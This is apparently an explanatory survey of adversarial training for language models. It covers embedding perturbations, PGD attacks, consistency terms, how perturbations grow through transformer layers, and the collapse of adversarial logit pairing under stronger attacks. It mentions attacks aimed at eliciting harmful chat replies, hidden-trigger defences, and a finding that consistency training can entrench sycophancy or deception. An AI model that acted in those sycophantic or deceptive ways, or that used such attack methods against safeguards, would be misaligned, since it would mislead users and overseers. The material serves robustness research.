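# Why small embedding perturbations can shift a language model's representations, and the case for a consistency term in adversarial training

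## Embeddings, hidden states and the terms of an adversarial training objective

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. For each training example, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that makes the network's answer as bad as possible, and the training step then adjusts the network to answer correctly despite the change. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. With language models, they usually change the vectors that represent words inside the model rather than the words themselves. Some also add a penalty on the distance between what the model computes for the original input and what it computes for the changed one. The argument for this penalty concerns the model's internal state.

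### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes this matrix with d rows and one column per vocabulary token, so each embedding is a column of d numbers. Let e stand for all the embeddings of one input.

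Most current language models are transformers, which pass e through a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token a new vector, computed from the token's previous vector and those of other tokens in the text. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer; "representation" and "activation" mean the same thing here. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its hidden states differ between a sentence about a river and one about a loan.

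The model scores each vocabulary word by comparing the last hidden state, h, with that word's output vector. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three words has read "The film was" and gives "good" a probability of 0.7, "fine" 0.2 and "bad" 0.1. If the right next word is "good", the ordinary training loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Older models of the BERT type, which classify text rather than write it, end in a small classifier that turns hidden states into probabilities for a few labels.

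### Why researchers perturb embeddings

A word cannot be changed by one per cent, as a pixel's brightness can. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, use the word "robust" as an example. One can swap a letter or substitute a near synonym, but neither is a principled way to raise the loss. Searching over such substitutions also takes a lot of computation, because a sentence of m words with n possible substitutes for each has (n+1)^m variants. Ten words with five substitutes each give about 60 million.

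Embeddings are lists of real numbers, so any small vector can be added to them. For this reason, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) moved the perturbation to the embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They offered the method only as a way to stabilise a classifier, not as a defence, because the perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

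*SecPO* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads), assumes that attackers can supply text but not arbitrary embeddings. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, on every task, the vocabulary token nearest to each perturbed embedding was the original token, so the perturbations changed the embeddings without changing the text. An embedding perturbation is therefore best understood as a training device, and whether the resulting robustness carries over to hostile text has to be tested.

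### The budget and the attack

A large enough change to the embeddings would turn any sentence into any other, so the perturbation, δ, needs a size limit, ε, called the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure δ. Under the max norm, no single number in δ may exceed ε in absolute value. Under the L2 norm, the length of the vector may not exceed ε. The limit may apply to each token separately or to the whole input at once. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses an L2 limit for each token of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings, depending on the model. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single limit of 0.1 for the whole perturbation, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

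Scale also matters because, with a fixed ε, a model could make every perturbation insignificant just by learning very large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them.

Within the budget, the attack looks for the δ that does the most damage. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

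δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Under the max norm, each coordinate may move by at most ε. If the loss were linear in the input, the best perturbation would move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM uses this rule, so for an embedding of two numbers with gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, it gives δ = (0.1, −0.1). The L2 version, which Miyato and colleagues used, rescales the gradient to length ε and gives δ = (0.06, −0.08). Random noise of the same size would change the loss far less, because in hundreds of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

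Real networks are not straight-line functions, so a stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

δ(t+1) = Π( δ(t) + α · sign(gradient at e + δ(t)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns δ to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step carries it outside. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because increasing the loss, as the attack does, is the same as descending its negative. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so "worst case" in this literature means the worst perturbation found in a few gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten.

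### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single optimisation problem. In the notation used here, with θ for the model's parameters, y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss, it reads:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, e + δ, y) )

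The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The algorithm runs PGD against the current parameters, holds the resulting δ fixed, and updates the parameters as if e + δ were an ordinary input with the right answer y. It then repeats with fresh perturbations, because the parameters have changed. The formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can produce a large loss. This guarantee does not cover the network's internal computations.

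The inner problem above describes an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the right answer without specifying which wrong answer replaces it. A targeted attack looks for the δ that maximises the probability of a particular wrong answer, ŷ. If there are only two possible answers, the attacks coincide, because lowering one probability raises the other. With three, they can differ. Given "The film was", an untargeted attack lowers the probability of "good" in whatever way is easiest, while an attack targeting "bad" raises the probability of "bad" even if raising that of "fine" would be easier. Xhonneux and colleagues chose the targeted form for chat models, reasoning that people who attack these models want a specific harmful reply. In that setting, the right answer is a refusal and ŷ is the harmful reply.

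### Three losses and their weights

Most of the methods in this area fit one template:

L = a·L_clean + b·L_adv + c·D(clean, perturbed)

L_clean is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input. L_adv is the loss on the perturbed input, measured against the desired answer. D is the consistency term, a distance between what the model produces for the two versions of the input. The weights a, b and c affect the results a good deal. The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues has b = 1 and the other two weights at zero. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses a weight of one half each. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the clean loss and the consistency term but drops the adversarial loss. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses all three terms in VILLA, a training method for models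 that handle images and text together.

Unlike the adversarial loss L_adv, the consistency term D does not depend on the correct answer. Altinisik and colleagues compare the two in a model with a single parameter θ that predicts y as θx. The adversarial loss is (θ(x+δ) − y)², and the consistency term is (θ(x+δ) − θx)², which simplifies to θ²δ². The consistency term reaches its minimum at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. A consistency term therefore cannot train a model by itself; something else in the objective has to reward correct answers. Africa and Mani (2026) make the corresponding point about large models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*: they can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive as well as consistently helpful.

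### Measuring the distance

Africa and Mani define consistency training broadly enough to cover everything from perturbed embeddings to reworded prompts. One chooses two views of an input, a quantity to compare (the model's outputs or its hidden states), and a distance. For outputs the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions P and Q over the same words,

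KL(P‖Q) = sum over words k of P(k) · ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

Let P be the clean distribution from the film example, with probabilities of 0.7 for "good", 0.2 for "fine" and 0.1 for "bad". Suppose a perturbation changes it to Q, with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. "Good" contributes 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, "fine" contributes nothing, and "bad" contributes 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110. The total, KL(P‖Q), is 0.126 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters, since KL(Q‖P) is 0.161. Jiang et al. and Gan et al. avoid choosing an order by adding the two, which gives the symmetrised KL divergence, here 0.287.

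Another perturbation might leave "good" at 0.7 but swap the other two probabilities, so that "fine" has 0.1 and "bad" has 0.2. The loss on the right answer is still −ln 0.7, but the KL divergence is 0.069. In this sense, according to Gan and colleagues, the KL term also keeps the model's confidence close to its value without the perturbation, while the adversarial loss only preserves the label.

Hidden states are not probabilities, so representation matching (a consistency term on hidden states) needs other distances. The squared L2 distance adds up the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, and one minus this is the cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The two distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. From a hidden state of (3, 4), a move to (6, 8)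 has a squared L2 distance of 25 and a cosine distance of zero, while a move to (4, 3) has distances of 2 and 0.04.

If gradients flow through both sides of the comparison, training can shrink D by moving the clean output towards the perturbed one, when the aim is the reverse. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by computing the clean output with a constant copy of the parameters, so that gradients flowed only through the perturbed output. This technique is now called stop-gradient.

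### The argument for a consistency term

With these definitions the argument comes down to four claims:

1. The attack selects the perturbation that changes the model's output the most.
2. The hidden states on the perturbed input therefore end up far from those on the original.
3. Neither the clean loss nor the adversarial loss penalises that distance.
4. The training objective therefore needs a term that does.

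*Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP* (2021) already pairs embedding perturbations with a loss that keeps the original and perturbed representations close. However, the steps in the argument for such a loss follow from one another less closely than they seem to.

The opening claim is only roughly true of the standard attack, which maximises the loss on the right answer. A targeted attack instead maximises the probability of one wrong answer. The claim is exactly true only of an attack that maximises the divergence itself, as in SMART.

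The inference from outputs to hidden states is weaker still. If the output changes, the last hidden state must have changed too, since the output is a fixed function of it, but it may not have moved far. For example, in a hidden state of two numbers, the score of "good" minus the score of "bad" could be ten times the first number, with the second having no effect. Lowering the first number by 0.2 would then turn odds of seven to one for "good" into roughly even odds, while shifting the second by 5 would not change the output. An attack on the output might therefore succeed while leaving the representation almost unchanged.

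The same example supports the claim about the ordinary losses, because neither would penalize the large shift in the second number. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of vision-language models, calls this combination of an unchanged output and a large internal drift "hidden instability". Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, describe a related ambiguity in safety training. A model that refuses a disguised harmful request may represent it as it represents the plain version, or it may represent it quite differently and turn to a refusal only at the last moment. Training on outputs does not distinguish between these two cases.

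Even so, the missing penalty justifies a consistency term only if the distance between the clean and perturbed representations does some harm, for instance by leaving the model open to attacks not used in training, and if ordinary adversarial training fails to close that distance as a by-product. Ordinary training might well close it, since one way to give the same answer to two inputs is to represent them alike.

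Later experiments test each step of the argument. Some measure how perturbations grow from layer to layer, and Wu and colleagues tracked changes in outputs and representations side by side. Both provide evidence on whether the hidden states diverge. Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models without an explicit consistency term, so their methods, CAT and CAPO, are the natural test of whether one is necessary. The image-classifier methods, SMART, and more recent work on matching hidden states in chat models all add some form of consistency penalty, so testing whether it helps requires comparing results with and without it.

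## How a small change to the embeddings grows inside a transformer

How far a perturbation moves a model's hidden states depends on how each layer changes the small difference between the original and perturbed inputs. For very small differences, calculus gives an approximation of this change, which also explains why an optimised perturbation can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size.

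### The Jacobian and its stretched directions

Write h(e) for the hidden state that a model computes from the embeddings e. When δ is tiny, h behaves almost like a linear function near e:

h(e + δ) − h(e) ≈ J δ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of h at e. Its (i, j) entry is the rate at which the i-th number of the hidden state changes with the j-th number of the embeddings. J depends on e, so each sentence has its own Jacobian.

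A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. Any matrix J has a set of perpendicular input directions, and J multiplies the length of vectors along each one by a factor called a singular value. The largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, is the most J can multiply the length of any vector.

Suppose one token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, and the Jacobian J has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1. J stretches a perturbation of length 1 to length 10 if the perturbation lies along the most stretched direction. A random perturbation of length 1 typically has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction. After J, its squared length averages (100 + 4,095)/4,096, or about 1.024, so its length grows by only about 1%.

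The attacks in adversarial training are chosen to raise the loss, not the distance between hidden states, so they don't necessarily follow the most stretched direction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the hidden state. Multiplying by Jᵀ weights each input direction by its singular value, which tilts the attack towards the stretched directions by an amount that depends on g. If the loss in the example depends only on the output of the stretched direction, the attack follows that direction and the perturbation grows to 10. If g has equal components along all 4,096 output directions, the perturbation grows only to about 1.8. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that attacks which change the output can leave representations nearly unchanged.

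### Multiplying across layers

A transformer applies its layers one after another, so the Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of the layers' Jacobians. If each of 32 layers stretches a perturbation by a factor of 1.1, it grows by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21. At 1.2 per layer, it grows by a factor of about 340. CROW, a defence against hidden triggers in language models, uses this product to justify keeping neighbouring layers alike.

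The calculation assumes that each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not happen. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. In general, the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) also uses this inequality as an upper limit, for models that receive their own output as input.

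The actual amplification can be far below the limit. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured both in Pythia, a family of small open models with public training checkpoints. For eight prompts of 16 tokens, he estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian and of the whole stack's, then divided the logarithm of the stack's norm by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' norms. A ratio of 1 would mean that the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. By the end of training, the ratio was 0.36 in the 6-layer model and 0.22 in the 12-layer one.

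Farid's figures for the 12-layer model imply that, after training, the whole stack can stretch a perturbation by a factor of about 1,000, whereas multiplying the maximum stretch factors of the individual layers would give tens of trillions. At initialisation, the two numbers are about 220 and 30,000. During training, individual layers become much more sensitive, but their most sensitive directions become less aligned.

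A factor of 1,000 is still large. It works out to about 1.8 per layer, well above the 1.1 in the example. Some of this growth may only reflect hidden states having larger norms in later layers, since Farid corrected the per-layer figures for that but not the whole-stack figure. The models are also very small. Even so, the measurement suggests that the product of layer norms is useless for predicting the total growth, and that a well-chosen perturbation can still grow a lot.

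### Residual connections, normalisation and the limits of a linear account

This growth depends on the transformer's blocks and the residual connections around them. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, so the Jacobian of the combined step is I + F, where I is the identity matrix and F is the block's own Jacobian.

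The identity part carries a perturbation forward even where the block does not respond to it. The effect of what the block adds depends on its direction. Suppose F returns a vector one tenth as long as the perturbation. If that vector points the same way as the perturbation, the step multiplies the perturbation's length by 1.1, and if it points the opposite way, by 0.9. If it is perpendicular, the factor is only about 1.005. Over 32 such steps, the perturbation grows 21-fold if the vector always points the same way, but only 1.17-fold if it is always perpendicular.

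Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size before it enters a block. The simplest kind makes the hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical. Normalisation removes the part of a perturbation that only lengthens or shortens the hidden state and divides the rest by the hidden state's magnitude. The same perturbation therefore changes the block's input proportionally less when the hidden state is larger. The residual connection keeps the removed part, however, so it can still reach later layers.

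In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured these pieces separately in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The attention and feed-forward blocks both had spectral norms above 1 at every layer. The feed-forward blocks also lengthened randomly oriented perturbations on average, except in the first few layers. They then added small random perturbations to one token and followed them through the model. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The perturbations did not grow by a constant factor at each layer in either model, although an optimised perturbation could behave differently.

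In the flat middle stretch, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 where the linear account predicts 1. So the Jacobian describes small random perturbations well, but not larger ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the space of hidden states after the first layer divides into regions within which small changes barely alter the output. The boundaries between these regions are sharp, and become sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes related "activation plateaus", where small perturbations to hidden states from ordinary text have little effect.

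Because of this nonlinearity, the Jacobian can also underestimate a perturbation's effect. When computed in the middle of a flat region, it predicts almost no change in the output, which is right for small steps but badly wrong for a step that crosses the region's boundary. A perturbation that projected gradient descent finds over several steps can therefore do more damage than the Jacobian at the starting point predicts.

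Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested a linear forecast on reworded questions rather than embedding perturbations. They took multiple-choice questions that the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and used gradients at its halfway point to predict which rewordings would make it answer wrongly. The forecast scored 0.683, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's margin of preference for the right answer on the original question scored higher, at 0.869, even though it includes no information about the rewording.

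Gradient estimates were more accurate closer to the output. At layer 54, ten layers from the end, replacing the last token's hidden state with the one from the reworded question moved the margin by 0.90 on average. The gradient's linear estimate was off by 0.18, about a fifth of the effect.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant avoids the linear approximation by bounding changes of any size. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

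‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this holds. The function 2x has a constant of 2. The function x² has none, because its slope grows without limit. For a differentiable function the constant equals the largest norm that its Jacobian reaches at any input. If the map from embeddings to a hidden state had a constant of K, no perturbation within a budget of ε could move that hidden state by more than Kε.

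Attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights come from a softmax over dot products, which score how well the token matches each of the others. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, the standard form of attention has no Lipschitz constant, meaning there is no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a small change to its input.

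The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Put the first token at 0. All its dot products are then 0, its weights are equal, and its output is the plain average of the tokens. Now move it slightly away from 0. The weights tilt towards tokens on one side, and the output changes at a rate of

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

where N is the number of tokens and a is a fixed number that comes from the model's parameters. With a = 1 and tokens at 0, 1 and −1, the rate is 1. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with tokens at 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. Since the tokens can lie as far apart as one likes, no K is large enough. Kim and colleagues also proposed a variant that scores tokens by the distance between them, which does have a Lipschitz constant for inputs of a given length.

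Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a model's token embeddings are bounded because its vocabulary is finite. Perturbed embeddings are bounded too, because the perturbation budget keeps each one close to a vocabulary embedding. Normalisation also keeps the vectors entering each attention block within some radius R that depends only on the model's parameters.

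In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) proved that, for inputs within such a radius, attention has a Lipschitz constant that grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. The result covers the masked attention of text-generating models, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. They also showed that some inputs of realistic length attain the √n rate, so the bound cannot be improved at those lengths. But if all n tokens are the same vector, attention does not amplify small perturbations, whatever n is.

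Ordinary text falls in between. In attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the length n around passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles, so a passage 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive. On inputs constructed to be as sensitive as possible, it grew like √n, which makes a passage 16 times as long four times as sensitive. In pretrained GPT-2, growth sometimes exceeded √n, apparently because longer inputs there also had larger vectors. Jaca and colleagues also saw growth of about √n in their model, so the milder rate may not be general.

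Sequence length n affects the bound twice when the perturbation budget applies to each token separately, as it does for Xhonneux and colleagues. The norm of the whole perturbation can then grow like √n, and the bound on the resulting change grows like n.

These results all concern a single attention layer. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so using that product as a bound is as loose as using the product of Jacobian norms. Some researchers enforce Lipschitz limits while training transformers, which restrains the growth of perturbations without a consistency term.

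### What happens inside models when the text changes

Most measurements of divergence in trained language models use reworded or misspelled text. A rewording replaces real tokens with other real tokens, often changes their number, and has no size limit. It also isn't optimised against the model, so it may start much further from the original than an embedding perturbation does and still do less harm. These measurements show how models handle naturally occurring differences, and they apply to optimised perturbations only by analogy. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) does attack the embedding layer's output vectors, but it treats the model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next few tokens, so it studies control over the output.

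Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave five models text with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar noise, and measured the cosine distance between clean and noisy hidden states at every layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the distance was large in the early layers and shrank by a fifth to three fifths by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew towards the output, with almost no recovery except for homophones. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of late to early divergence rose with model size, from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion.

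More divergence did not mean more mistakes. On another set of typing errors, Llama-3-8B's representations diverged about five times as much as Phi-3.5's by the final layer, but Llama-3-8B kept 87 to 90 per cent of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60 to 72 per cent.

Within a single model, problems whose answers change do show more divergence. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed either the characters' names or the way numbers were written ("$5" became "5 dollars") in 677 school-level maths problems. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 29 to 45 per cent of the problems. To find where the divergence began, they used the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state into word probabilities with the model's own output step, and recorded the first layer at which the most probable word differed between the two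 versions. In Mistral-7B this was layer 9.1 on average when the answer went wrong and layer 11.6 when it did not. The gaps in the other two models were also about two layers.

They also computed a "Cascading Amplification Index", the share of later layers at which the divergence between the two sets of word probabilities increased. Steady compounding would give a value near 1. The averages for the problems that went wrong were 0.62 in Mistral-7B, 0.55 in Llama-3-8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.55, 0.51 and 0.47 for the rest. Even in failures, divergence rose at only about half of the layers. The index was a weak predictor of failure, scoring between 0.56 and 0.68 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The contrast between the groups did grow across layers. In Mistral-7B, the failures diverged 1.7 times as much as the other problems at layer 4 and 9.9 times as much at the last layer.

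Measuring only the size of a difference ignores its direction, which Hu and colleagues found matters a great deal. They took 72 reworded questions that Qwen3-32B had got wrong and edited the last token's hidden state at layer 54. Moving it halfway back towards its value on the original question restored the right answer in 51.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.78 per cent for a random move of the same length. In another experiment they kept the size of the difference fixed and changed only its direction, using the direction from a rewording of the same question that the model had answered correctly. This restored the right answer in 33 of 44 cases (75 per cent), compared with about 39 per cent for matched random directions.

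The evidence for a consistency term is mixed. On a larger set of 187 failures, completely removing the difference between hidden states at layer 54 restored 80.7 per cent of the answers, which suggests that this difference causes much of the damage. But a smaller difference did not reliably lead to a better answer. In Gemma 4 31B, among edits that started out equally close to the clean hidden state, those that left a smaller gap seven layers later did not rescue more answers. The experiments also found no single harmful direction common to all inputs, since each correction came from that question's own clean version. A penalty on the distance between hidden states treats all directions alike, so it may reduce differences that do not affect the answer.

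The choice of layer raises a similar problem, because the layer where representations drift furthest is not obviously the one at which to penalise the drift. Labiosa and colleagues also tested at which layers restoring the clean hidden state would recover the right answer, and at which layers a small trainable add-on could repair the damage. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the two models where the restoring method worked reliably, it worked best at early layers, and recovery tended to be lowest where divergence was highest. Add-ons, however, did the most harm at early layers, apparently because they disturbed every later layer's handling of clean text, and the deepest placement was the safest. The correlations are uncertain, because neighbouring layers are so alike that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent data points.

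The same paper also tested a loss, similar to the consistency term, that kept the adapted model's hidden states close to those of the original model. This seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but when the model had enough tokens to finish its reasoning, the loss lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, come closest to linking distance with worst-case behaviour. They used 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases, and scored Llama-2-13b-chat's replies with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. For each request, they took the paraphrase with the worst reply and measured its L2 distance from the original at layer 20 of 40. Larger distances tended to go with larger drops in quality, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This modest correlation does not show that distance causes the drop, since a paraphrase that changes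 the request more might well produce both.

Fu and Barez's training method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, looks for the largest perturbation of the hidden states that keeps the change in loss within a fixed limit, whereas most attacks fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the loss. They reason that a true paraphrase should not make the right reply much less likely. The model then trains to give the right reply with the perturbation in place, alongside ordinary training on clean data. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this raised the worst-case win rate, the rate at which a judge preferred the model's worst reply to a reference answer, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The objective trains the model to answer well from distant hidden states but does not penalise the distance itself, so the results don't show whether pulling those states closer would have worked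 better.

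## Image classifiers: adversarial logit pairing and TRADES

Researchers penalised the gap between clean and perturbed outputs in image classifiers well before anyone tried it on chat models. The mathematics is the same as for embeddings, except that the input x is a list of pixel values and the perturbation δ changes those values directly. Adversarial logit pairing, published in 2018, seemed to make classifiers much more robust, but most of that gain disappeared within months. TRADES, published in 2019, included a theorem explaining why a consistency term should help, and it has held up much better, though not in every setting.

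### Adversarial logit pairing

By early 2018, adversarial training worked on small images but not on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Under strong attacks, the best defended ImageNet classifier was right about 1.5% of the time. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised this to 3.9% by training on batches that were half clean and half perturbed. They then added a penalty on the model's logits, the scores it gives each class before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

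L = L_label + λ · average over images of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

L_label is the ordinary loss on the mixed batch, f(x) is the list of logits for image x, and D is an L2 distance. A standard PGD attack on the label loss produces δ.

Kannan and colleagues justified the penalty with an early form of the argument for a consistency term. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to answer "cat" for a perturbed picture of a cat, but it doesn't teach the model that the picture is a version of one particular cat picture. They expected the pairing term to teach this and so improve the model's internal representations, although the term acts only on the outputs. They suggested matching representations as a next step.

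Pairing logits is stricter than pairing probabilities. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, so the KL divergence between those probabilities is zero, but the logits are far apart in L2 distance. On the MNIST handwritten digits, logit pairing beat a KL penalty borrowed from virtual adversarial training.

The reported gains varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 93.2% to 96.4% with a pairing weight λ of 1, and any weight from about 0.2 to 1 worked. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a weight of 0.5 raised it from 44.4% to 46.9%, while weights above 2 gave no benefit over plain adversarial training. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, while clean accuracy fell slightly to 72%. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, took at most ten steps, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0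 to 255.

Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two random unperturbed images, usually of different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Both add random noise to the training images. They had included clean pairing only to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the adversarial examples, and were surprised that it worked. Logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under attack. There is no obvious reason why making the logits of a 3 resemble those of an 8 should protect a classifier, and in hindsight this was a reason to doubt the results.

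### The same models under stronger attacks

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps and the same pixel budget, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

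The result is not fully comparable with the claimed 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted it but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model was also trained with only a clean loss and the pairing term, without the adversarial loss their paper recommended.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own logit pairing models on three datasets. They varied the attack's step size and number of steps, and restarted it from many random points within the perturbation budget. On MNIST, the logit-squeezing model had 70.6% accuracy under the default attack of 40 small steps from one starting point. Taking 200 much larger steps cut this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts cut it to 5.0%. The clean logit pairing model's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. Kannan and colleagues had released an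 adversarial logit pairing model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

They also compared adversarial training with and without the pairing term, which is a more direct test of whether a consistency term helps. The table gives accuracy in per cent under their strongest attack.

| Dataset | Half-clean batches | The same, with pairing | All-adversarial batches | The same, with pairing |
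|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 16.5 |

(CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The budget there was twice the usual one, which is why the figures are so low.)

Pairing helped by 1.7 to 4.1 points when half of each batch was clean. When every training image was adversarial, it made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, though it lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether an even stronger attack would remove the remaining gains.

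### How a consistency penalty can hide a weakness

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to harmful inputs, although those inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) documented the problem shortly before logit pairing appeared. It found that seven of nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

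To see how masking works, suppose that the perturbation is a single number between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.1 at the clean input, 0. It rises to a small peak of 0.3 at −0.2 and falls again further left. On the right, it falls until the perturbation reaches 0.3, then rises to a peak of 3 at 0.9. A gradient attack that starts at 0 and takes small steps goes left and stops at −0.2. The model then appears safe, since a loss of 0.3 means a probability of 0.74 for the right answer, but at 0.9 that probability is only 0.05. An attack that starts at a random point finds the higher peak if it starts to the right of 0.3, which happens about 35% of the time. An image has thousands of pixel values, and useful starting points can be far rarer, which is why Mosbach and colleagues needed so many restarts.

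Training can produce such a surface because it measures the consistency term only at the perturbation that a short attack finds. The training loss therefore does not distinguish between a model that is robust, giving nearly the same output everywhere within the budget, and one whose surface makes the attack stop at a harmless perturbation.

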